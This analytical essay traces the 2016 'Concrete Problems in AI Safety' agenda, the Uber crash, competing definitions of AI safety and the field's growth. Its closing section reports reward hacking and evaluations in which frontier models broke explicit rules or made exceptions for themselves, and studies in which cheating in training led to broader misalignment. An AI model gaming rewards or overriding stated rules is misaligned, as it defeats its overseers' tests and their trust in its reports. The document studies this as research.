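| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
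|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

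The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second, so it was roughly 110 metres away when its radar first detected her. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, which stops a car in $v^2/2a = 20^2/(2 \times 7) \approx 29$ metres, plus some more while the braking builds up, so there was plenty of room to stop. But every time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, which was its evidence that she was walking across the road.

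Uber had also programmed the car not to brake during the first second of an emergency, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent stops. The operator got no warning when that second began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid the collision, and Uber had not allowed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently a fifth of a second before impact.

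The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings.

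Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause, but the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the safety culture. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closer to Raji and Dobbe's reading when he called the failures of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

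The 2016 list covers this case better than Raji and Dobbe allow, but under distribution shift rather than safe exploration. Safe exploration concerns an agent that tries actions to learn from them, which this car was not doing. Amodei and colleagues also wanted systems that recognise when they are performing badly, and a label that keeps switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object" is a good sign that something is wrong. Software that slowed the car whenever this happened might have saved the woman's life. Some of Uber's later repairs were similar technical changes, which let the software keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it and brake hard to soften a crash.

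No machine learning research agenda covered the other repairs. Uber put the second operator back and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It knew that its software was unfinished and would make mistakes, so the safety of the test depended on the safeguards around the software. A researcher working through the 2016 list might well have found the classification fault, but would have had no reason to ask who was checking the camera.

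The fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 is a related example. The driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time, so the car met the technical requirement that people can interrupt it. But he had come to rely on it too much and did nothing. MIRI's researchers had worked hard on how to stop a machine from resisting its off switch, but such resistance played no part in this crash.

### Harm that the designer can live with

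Raji and Dobbe's other two cases are shorter but raise a deeper difficulty. The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, exposed customers' private records. Customers sued, and Netflix cancelled a contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that it would have done so without the unusually strong protection that American law gives to video records. The harm came from how the company tried to improve its algorithm, not from a fault in the algorithm itself.

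The 2016 definition of an accident compares what a system does with what its designer intended, so it does not cover cases where the designer is satisfied with the result but other people are harmed. Amodei and colleagues partly recognized this. They called side effects a stand-in for "negative externalities", meaning harms to other people, and wanted agents that understand those people well enough not to harm their interests. But this would not help people who object to the company's decision to build the agent.

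In the medical case, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool that used IBM's Watson. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the tool's advice.

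Good feedback was scarce, which makes this a problem of scalable oversight. A machine learning researcher would naturally look for ways to learn more from limited feedback. Raji and Dobbe suggest the alternative of accepting that some jobs don't suit machine learning. They point out that Watson did better in genomics, where the data are structured and consistent. Abandoning a project is sometimes the safest choice, but it is hard to publish a machine learning paper about doing so.

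### Were these subjects left out or left to others?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) has an obvious defence, since it expressed strong support for "work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy". Near the end, it also described research on such topics as urgent, promising and likely to be linked to its own. Any list of five problems has to omit something, and trying to cover every way AI can hurt people would have made the paper less concrete.

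This is a good answer to anyone who says that the authors did not care about present harms. It is a weaker answer to Raji and Dobbe, whose main complaint is about accidents such as the Tempe crash, and accidents are the paper's own subject.

The subjects are also hard to keep apart. Amodei's example of the Google photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas was a case of racial bias as well. One researcher might try to make the software report its uncertainty, while another might ask who chose the training pictures and why nobody caught the problem before release. Both are worth doing, but the five problems included only the first.

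Leaving out present harms was probably a reasonable tradeoff in 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written to get machine learning researchers to start experiments, and those researchers could not have reformed Uber. The omission caused problems later, as "AI safety" became the name of a field with its own money and influence, and people began to argue over who belonged in it.

### Competing definitions

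*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three ideas of what the field is. This report added the examples in the table.

| Conception | What counts as AI safety | A study of bias in hiring software | Bostrom's argument about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Research on catastrophic harm from future AI | No | Yes |
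| Engineering | Research that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Only if it uses those methods | No |

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers profess the Safety Conception but behave as if one of the narrower ones were true. They ask which definition is best, judging each by whether it explains what holds the field together and whether using it would reduce harm. They choose the Safety Conception on both counts. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on present systems, so a definition that mentions only future catastrophes fits it badly. The causes of present harms and future catastrophes also overlap. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data.

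They also identify the premise the bet depends on. Under the Catastrophic Conception, an experiment on a present system counts as safety research only if its lessons will carry over to future ones. Two teams could do nearly the same experiment, and only the team that already worried about catastrophe would think to claim that its lessons carry over. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping. It can work that way, but the claim may also be true of one experiment and false of another, so a funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe has to ask whether it is true.

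Their argument about reducing harm is less convincing. They imagine a field that ranks projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and conclude that it would prevent more harm than a field with a narrower focus. This is close to true by definition. Real funders can't measure expected harm directly. They can count the victims of a biased hiring program but have to guess at the chance of extinction, so work on catastrophe could lose out in a merged field for reasons other than merit. The two philosophers acknowledge that even the broad definition leaves some things out. For example, questions about who may legitimately hold power over others are not just about harm.

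Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked instead at what researchers publish. They searched two large databases for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search closed on 1 November 2023 with 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers, including the 2016 one, added 117. They then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383 after dropping those that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

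Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which includes work on classifiers that tolerate mislabelled training data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that tamper with their own reward and the few papers on superintelligence. They concluded that dividing the field into near-term and existential problems "may oversimplify" it, because the two share methods and vocabulary, especially in reinforcement learning.

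The search terms determined much of this result. "Robust" is a very common word in machine learning, and the review left out the online forums and most of the preprints in which people discuss extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. They also welcome the field's breadth, since it could attract people who dislike talk of existential risk. Critch would probably have taken the same numbers as evidence of drift, because a field whose most common topic is noisy data does not do well on the direction test.

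### Who writes papers with whom

The best-known figures on the split come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labeled each author based on that author's papers.

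The main measure is homophily, the share of co-author ties that join two people from the same group. It came to 83.1 per cent overall, with 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. These figures fit together if, for every 100 ties across the divide, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

$$\frac{277 + 214}{277 + 214 + 100} \approx 83.1\%.$$

The split is real, because the share would have been about 51 per cent if authors with the same numbers of ties had chosen partners regardless of group. But the calculation has no category for mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out of this figure or assigned each of them to a side. Because half of the regular authors have used both vocabularies, the field is less divided than the headline figure suggests.

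Roytburg and Miller also found that the 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This result is widely quoted as 5 per cent of papers carrying more than 85 per cent of the connections between the groups, but it is about authors, not papers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

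The keywords are also crude. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "honesty", and the ethics list includes "transparency", so an ordinary phrase in an abstract can change a paper's label.

More importantly, the bet aimed to close a different gap, between people who feared very powerful AI and people who built machine learning systems. Roytburg and Miller put both groups on the same side, since their safety list includes both "existential risk" and "distributional shift". The 83.1 per cent figure could be the same whether the 2016 bridge succeeded or failed completely.

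### Where the two fields meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, went beyond co-authorship and had a language model assess how each of 3,555 papers dealt with the other field. The model classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 59 papers seriously combined the two fields' concerns, and 32 attacked the other field. "Disengaged" is a harsh word for a paper on the inner workings of neural networks that doesn't mention fairness, since most papers in any field ignore neighbouring fields.

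Among the exceptions, reward modelling, which includes RLHF, came up in about 25 per cent of the bridging papers and 38 per cent of the hostile ones, compared with only 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. Reward modelling raises the question of whose preferences a system learns. None of the bridging or hostile papers dealt with robustness to attack, but 20 per cent of the disengaged ones did. Researchers on present harms have therefore had most to say about reward modelling, the part of the 2016 agenda with the closest ties to long-term alignment, while robustness has remained a technical speciality.

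Raji and Dobbe's complaint about the neglect of the people around the machine is still relevant. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of human subjects are valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less and to work less often with other disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference for both communities, so the wider field may be more divided than their sample. They cite explainable AI research as a warning. Researchers in that field assumed that explanations of a system's output would help people make better decisions, but later tests on people found that explanations could make them rely on the system too much.

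## How the field grew after 2016, and how much the bet explains

OpenAI's safety team had two people in July 2017. One count of the field in 2025 has 15 safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and the institute did not exist in 2017. Safety research obviously grew, but it is hard to say how fast, because that depends on what the person counting means by safety. It is even harder to say how much of the growth came from the bet.

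### Counting people

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the field in 2022 at about 300 full-time technical researchers, plus 100 people working on policy and other non-technical subjects. Its author repeated the exercise in 2025 and got about 600 technical and 500 non-technical people. The author lists every safety organisation that turns up in a search, then uses its team page and publications to guess how many people there work on safety full time.

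The two totals imply that technical staff grew by $(600/300)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 26$ per cent a year, and the whole field by $(1100/400)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 40$ per cent. But the curves the author fitted to the 2025 data show slower growth, at 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest.

The gap comes mostly from how past staff numbers were estimated. The 2025 version uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since it opened, so it lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look too slow. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals makes growth look too fast, because the later list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier one.

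Readers with inside knowledge offered corrections. One who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI, while the author had estimated about 50. If the true number was 30, growth to 600 works out at 35 per cent a year. Someone at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, not 10. Their larger criticism was that the list includes some university research groups but misses a lot of safety work, in universities and elsewhere, by people and organisations that don't label themselves as working on AI safety.

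So technical staff probably grew by between 20 and 35 per cent a year. That is very fast for a profession but unremarkable for AI. The number of papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences grew by about 35 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, and OpenAI went from roughly 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025. By headcount, technical safety research has at best kept pace with AI research, and it has grown more slowly than the biggest companies.

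### Counting papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to screen the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, nearly 56,000 in all. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, 744 in 2025, and 999 in 2026, not counting NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted papers at ten conferences in a similar way and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when safety overtook AI ethics for the first time. The agreement between the two counts is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both used DeepSeek's language models and much the same definition of safety. However, Silva reran a sample with another developer's model, and the two models' decisions about which papers to keep for closer reading matched 98 per cent of the time.

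Both definitions are deliberately narrow. They cover misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, and put ordinary robustness in a separate "reliability" class. This matters for judging the bet because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had asked for research on distribution shift, but most 2018 papers on that topic would not count under either definition.

Broader definitions of safety give higher counts but a much flatter trend in its share of research. *Brainrot* (2026), which covers generative AI at the leading conferences, shows safety growing from about 600 papers in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025, but only from 9 to 12 per cent of the total. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, uses a still broader definition. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312 per cent. Yet safety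 was still only about 2 per cent of AI research, the same share as in ETO's earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, whose data ended a year before. ETO trained a model to find anything "in the ballpark" of safety. Robert Bosch, the car-parts maker, ranks eighth among companies in ETO's *AI safety* data, which gives some idea of how broad the category is. ETO warns that some of the articles the model finds are false positives.

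| Measure | Start | End | Growth per year | AI research over the same years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% | 35% |
| All safety staff | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 40% | 35% |
| Papers at three conferences, narrow definition | 9 (2019) | 744 (2025) | 109% | 29% |
| Papers at ten conferences, narrow definition (Silva) | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) | 107% | 24% |
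| Papers at leading conferences, broad definition (*Brainrot*) | 600 (2022) | 2,000 (2025) | 49% | about 40% |
| All articles, very broad definition (ETO) | – | up 312% (2018–2023) | 33% | about the same |

The last column uses accepted papers at the relevant conferences, except in the bottom row, where the figure follows from the steady 2 per cent share. For comparison, all publications in information and computer science grew by about 11 or 12 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024, based on the totals in *Reproducibility* (2025).

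If safety staff grow by a quarter each year while safety papers double, other people must be writing many of the papers. The three-conference count included a full-text search for known safety organisations and funders, which found at least one behind 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 papers that could be retrieved from 2026. So 800 of the 945 additional papers had no visible tie to the organised safety field. The search misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, far too few to change the result.

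Recruitment seems to have gone well, since hundreds of outsiders now write papers that fit even a narrow definition of safety. Progress in steering research toward long-term alignment looks weaker. Silva classed just 28 of 2,182 papers as being about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The three-conference count put about 100 of 2,328 in the same categories, so the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight. None of these numbers show what brought the outsiders in.

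### Which explanations fit the dates

The bet is only one of many possible explanations for the field's growth. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and in May 2015 Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* described the media as relentlessly focused on the worries of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. When announcing the 2016 paper, Olah acknowledged that AI safety risks had "received a lot of public attention". Philanthropic funding arrived at about the same time. Then language models improved, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and public warnings followed in 2023.

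The narrow paper counts don't support any of the early causes. Five years after the book and three years after the paper, the three conferences accepted nine safety papers between them. The sharp rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the share went from 1.5 per cent to about 4 per cent in both counts. Conference papers appear some months after submission, so work on most of the 2024 papers probably began after ChatGPT's release.

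The growth in safety benchmarks also coincided with the release of GPT-4 and the surge of public attention. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, reports that the number of new ones rose by 307 per cent in 2023, then fell by 18 per cent in 2024.

The effect of new AI products on the field's growth is harder to separate from the effect of public warnings. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and the signatories.) The statement came six months after ChatGPT and about two months after GPT-4, so their effects can't be distinguished in yearly counts.

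The warnings explain governments' involvement better than the bet does. World leaders met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and Britain founded its AI Safety Institute the same year. About two-fifths of the technical staff in the 2025 headcount work at organisations that opened in 2023 or later.

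The products seem to have been the stronger pull for academics. Silva found that safety papers shifted over the six years from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models. That shift is easier to explain by researchers' interest in a new technology that millions of people were using and anyone could test than by a warning about extinction.

Where the growth happened is also evidence against the bet as the main cause, at least under the broad definition. In ETO's data, safety articles with American authors grew by 66 per cent from 2019 to 2024, compared with 365 per cent for China and 1,481 per cent for India. The circle that wrote, funded and promoted the 2016 list was Californian and British. Some of the growth in China and India must reflect how fast AI research of every kind grew there.

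Money explains only a little of the volume of safety papers. Safety papers at the three conferences credit Open Philanthropy 120 times, more than ten times as often as any other philanthropic funder, but that is about 5 per cent of the total. Its money may have mattered more in the early years, when most of the few safety papers had some organised backing, but that sample is only nine papers. It is also unclear whether money limits the field now. *Expert Survey* (2025) still described funding as inadequate, but one comment in the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* called talent, not funding, the field's "binding constraint".

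### Opinion moved before the papers did

The best evidence for an earlier cause comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has repeatedly asked authors at the main machine learning conferences how much society should prioritise safety research. In 2016, 49 per cent wanted it prioritised more than it was. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), published that August, put the figure at 69 per cent. ChatGPT came out three months later, so it can't have caused the rise. In 2023, after ChatGPT and the warnings, the figure was 70 per cent.

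Safety research became more respectable between 2016 and 2022. The bet is a plausible cause, since it was meant to have this effect, but so are GPT-3 and the general pace of AI progress. One reasonable reading is that researchers warmed to the subject first and began to work on it in large numbers once there were impressive models to work on. If that's right, the bet explains little about the timing of the boom, but it does more to explain why so few people scorned the research.

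Approving of safety research takes little commitment, though. The survey's definition includes making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how policy could maximise AI's public benefits, neither of which requires any belief in catastrophe. The 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also described Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Only 15 per cent of those invited took part.

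The limits are clearer in a rival survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 about the one thing that worried them most about AI. Deliberate malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, while 5 per cent named hype, 4 per cent alignment and control, and 3 per cent existential risk.

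O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put probabilities on extinction, as if building AI gave them special knowledge of the future. That's fair, but their own question misses anyone who ranks extinction second. The two surveys are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Most researchers would like more safety work, but few think of catastrophe first, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addressed exactly that audience in 2016.

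Better evidence about what caused the growth is conceivable. The Future of Life Institute turned down about 260 applicants in 2015, and comparing the later work of those who narrowly missed a grant with that of those who narrowly won one would give a decent estimate of what the grants achieved. A similar comparison could test whether the list redirected research. If it did, the number of papers on its five problems should have grown faster than the number on neighbouring subjects it left out, and should have done so before ChatGPT. Asking some of the 800 papers' authors why they wrote them could also help.

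### What researchers said when somebody asked

A few people have studied recruitment directly. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductions to safety to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at the three main conferences. The researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

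Three of the eight pieces were by people who co-wrote the 2016 paper. Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how AI changes as it grows came first on all three ratings. John Schulman's answers to common objections came fourth overall, and a talk by Christiano came sixth. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last, although both were popular among people who already worried about the subject. In their comments, readers asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted evidence. They disliked philosophy and the emphasis on existential risk.

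So the people who made the bet had judged their audience well. But the ratings measured how much people enjoyed the reading, and nobody asked whether it changed their minds. Commenters on the study pointed out that Steinhardt's winning essays barely mention alignment. One guessed that a typical researcher would read them and "basically go on with their career unaffected". Another replied that getting people to think about related topics might make them more receptive later. A third was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments for their appeal.

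The design had other weaknesses. All the participants read the pieces in the same order. Gates's own talk came second, and the participants knew that Gates was running the survey and had not paid them yet. Famous names may also have helped some pieces, since the researchers could see who had written each one.

Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers early in 2022, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two of the conferences. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 76 per cent had heard of AI safety and 41 per cent of AI alignment. Of the 55 people who gave an answer on whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The true proportion was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already dismissed the arguments.

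The interested researchers commonly wanted specific technical problems that suited their existing skills. Some of the others said they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had offered both almost six years earlier. These responses are good evidence that the paper identified the obstacle correctly, but also that its remedy had not reached much of the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported that many AI experts still had little exposure to the basic ideas of safety.

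The interviews seem to have worked rather well. Five or six months later, 51 per cent of the interviewees said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent had done something new at work because of it. Oddly, none of that 15 per cent had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. People's stated interest may be a poor guide to what they do, which is a problem for every survey here.

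### Where the six authors went

The bet could also have had an effect through the six authors' own later work, which counts of papers and attitudes don't capture. At least five of them stayed involved in safety for years afterwards and built a good deal of the field.

Amodei and Olah were among seven people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic in early 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Amodei's sister and co-founder Daniela lists "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and GPT-3 among the team's earlier joint work. Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. Steinhardt built a research group at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that develops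 tools for examining AI systems. Schulman stayed at OpenAI until 2024, then spent a few months at Anthropic before joining another start-up.

In the 2025 headcount, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center, METR, Transluce and Steinhardt's group together have 99 technical safety staff, about a sixth of the total. This is a larger visible connection to the paper than anything in the publication data. It isn't evidence that the paper recruited people, since Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt were committed to the cause before they wrote it, but the people they hired may well be recruits.

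Anthropic was also founded on this bet. Amodei told the interviewer that its founders saw "getting a foothold on problems today" as a way to learn about the future. They wanted methods that would help with present models and generalise to later ones, or at least teach people something about those later models. He added that suitable models had appeared only in the last couple of years, and that this "maybe wasn't even true five years ago", in 2017. If he was right, the 2016 paper directed people to work on systems that were not yet much like the ones that motivated it.

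Anthropic's influence goes well beyond its papers. It can put a safety method into a product without submitting anything to a conference, and it can set an example for rivals. In 2023 it published an early framework for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

A less flattering reading is that these careers made AI more powerful sooner. Anthropic's founding team was known for GPT-3 and for its work on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it gets bigger. Those laws gave companies a reason to spend more. Daniela Amodei described capabilities as the "central pillar" of Anthropic's research, with safety work wrapped around it like a helix. A company that sells leading models also puts pressure on its competitors, whatever its motives.

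Amodei's defence was that a large model is a sort of infrastructure, like a computer cluster, and that what matters is what people build on it. This is hard to reconcile with other things the two of them said in the same conversation, because they described models changing with scale in ways that clusters don't. He explained that abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. A model with five billion parameters always gets three-digit addition wrong, while one with a hundred billion gets it right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. She said that larger models show new safety problems, including something that looks like lying.

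He also said that "everyone has one nowadays", and mentioned large language models from DeepMind, Google, China, South Korea and Israel. In his favour, this suggests that others would have built such models without him. But GPT-3 had come out less than two years earlier, and its success probably had something to do with how quickly the others followed.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally reject the objection that people should avoid alignment work if it has some chance of advancing capabilities. Many of them do such work, which gives them a reason to reject the objection, but they also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would be stricter.

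Newcomers who have never met the six authors now face the same trade-off. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists funded fellowships and residencies for people outside the usual hiring routes. Most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, led 48 of the safety papers at the three big conferences, more than any other organisation. But in another comment from the 2026 survey of safety leaders, a respondent described most existing fellowships as "internship programmes for the labs". The respondent thought that was fine, but wanted the field to do more to attract experienced people who could start organisations.

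## Reward hacking from a 2016 video game to the agents of 2026: does near-term work carry over?

Of the five 2016 problems, reward hacking is the fairest test of whether near-term work carries over, because researchers have now seen it in both a simple game-playing program and the most capable agents on the market.

### The boat that never finished

Six months after the list came out, Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark published OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which described an agent that played CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

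The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing each turn to hit them as they came back, and did not finish the race. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average, it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

That scoring rule came with the game, not from OpenAI. It had probably worked well enough because people who play a racing game want to win the race, whatever the score rewards.

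Google DeepMind (2020) explained the failure in terms of reward for intermediate steps. Such a reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based", which means that it pays for a change of position. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the distance along the course at position $s$, and pay the boat $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the payments for a lap through three positions cancel:

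$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_0)-\Phi(s_2)] = 0.$$

Because the targets reappear, the rewards from repeated laps add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clean race takes two minutes and hits 40 targets, while a lap of the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds and hits 3. In two minutes the boat can do 16 laps and hit 48 targets, 20 per cent more than in the clean race.

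This repair requires someone to know what counts as progress. That is easy on a race course, but for a program that writes software or gives medical advice, defining progress may be as hard as defining the goal.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, shows that a better score on a stand-in reward guarantees little about the true reward. It defines a stand-in as hackable if some change in behaviour raises the stand-in reward while lowering the true one. If the agent can mix its actions with any probabilities, the stand-in is always hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant or, trivially, both rank all behaviour in the same order.

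For example, suppose someone moves the targets in the boat game so that finishing earns 100 points, circling 50 and drifting 0. Finishing is now the best behaviour by either standard. But an agent that finishes 30 per cent of the time and otherwise drifts averages 30 points, while one that finishes 20 per cent of the time and otherwise circles averages 60. Going from the first agent to the second doubles the average score but reduces the number of finished races.

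The result shows that some apparent improvement makes the agent's behavior worse, but not that training will produce that change. In this example, an agent that reached the maximum score would finish every race. Still, the result supports the suspicion of Amodei and colleagues that reward hacking was "a deep and general problem".

Amodei and Clark suggested three ways to avoid this problem. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would finish the course. It could learn from people's judgements of its play, and a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. Or it could train on many similar games and learn the common-sense goal of finishing the race. They noted that this last approach might fail, because an agent trained on games where leaving the road carries only a small penalty might leave the road in a setting where doing so is much more harmful.

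Companies later applied the first two ideas to language models, as instruction tuning and RLHF. The third idea also came true in a sense, because a model trained on an enormous amount of text can explain the purpose of a boat race.

### Agents that can state the rule they break

Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) dates many publicised cases of reward hacking to the period since late 2024, and they involve powerful reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This suggests that misunderstanding the task is not the only cause of reward hacking, since better understanding would then have removed most of it.

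Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its evaluations in July 2026. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbade. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

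Unlike the boat, these models already had the relevant rules, but something in their training had led them to give the score more weight. This difference matters because the 2016 remedies mostly supply information about what people want.

According to The Decoder, AISI also warned that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, since a more capable model could find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. The 2016 paper observed that people could correct the hacks of simple systems during development at little cost, such as some lost advertising revenue, but it too expected worse from agents that act over longer periods.

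### From cheating to something worse

An AI that steers a boat in circles to collect points is still very different from one that resists its makers. For most of the decade, the case for a link between the two was based on their similarity, since both systems pursue the objective as written.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more direct connection, finding that models that learned to reward hack in realistic training became misaligned more broadly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a later Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

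This kind of result is the best evidence that a mundane problem can lead to the feared one, because here the mundane problem helps cause it. If the result holds up, an engineer who fixes a faulty test in a training task is also helping with long-term alignment, even if they have never thought about extinction.

However, the November experiment was partly artificial, so it shows that learning to cheat can spoil a model's wider behaviour but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Developers who spot cheating can fix the task before the model learns much from it, so the risk depends partly on how much cheating they miss.

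One plausible explanation for the effect is that language models have learned from text in which people who cheat also tend to lie and cover things up, so rewarding one habit strengthens the others. The agent that played CoastRunners had no such associations. If this explanation is right, the danger is real but specific to language models, and nobody could have found it by studying CoastRunners.

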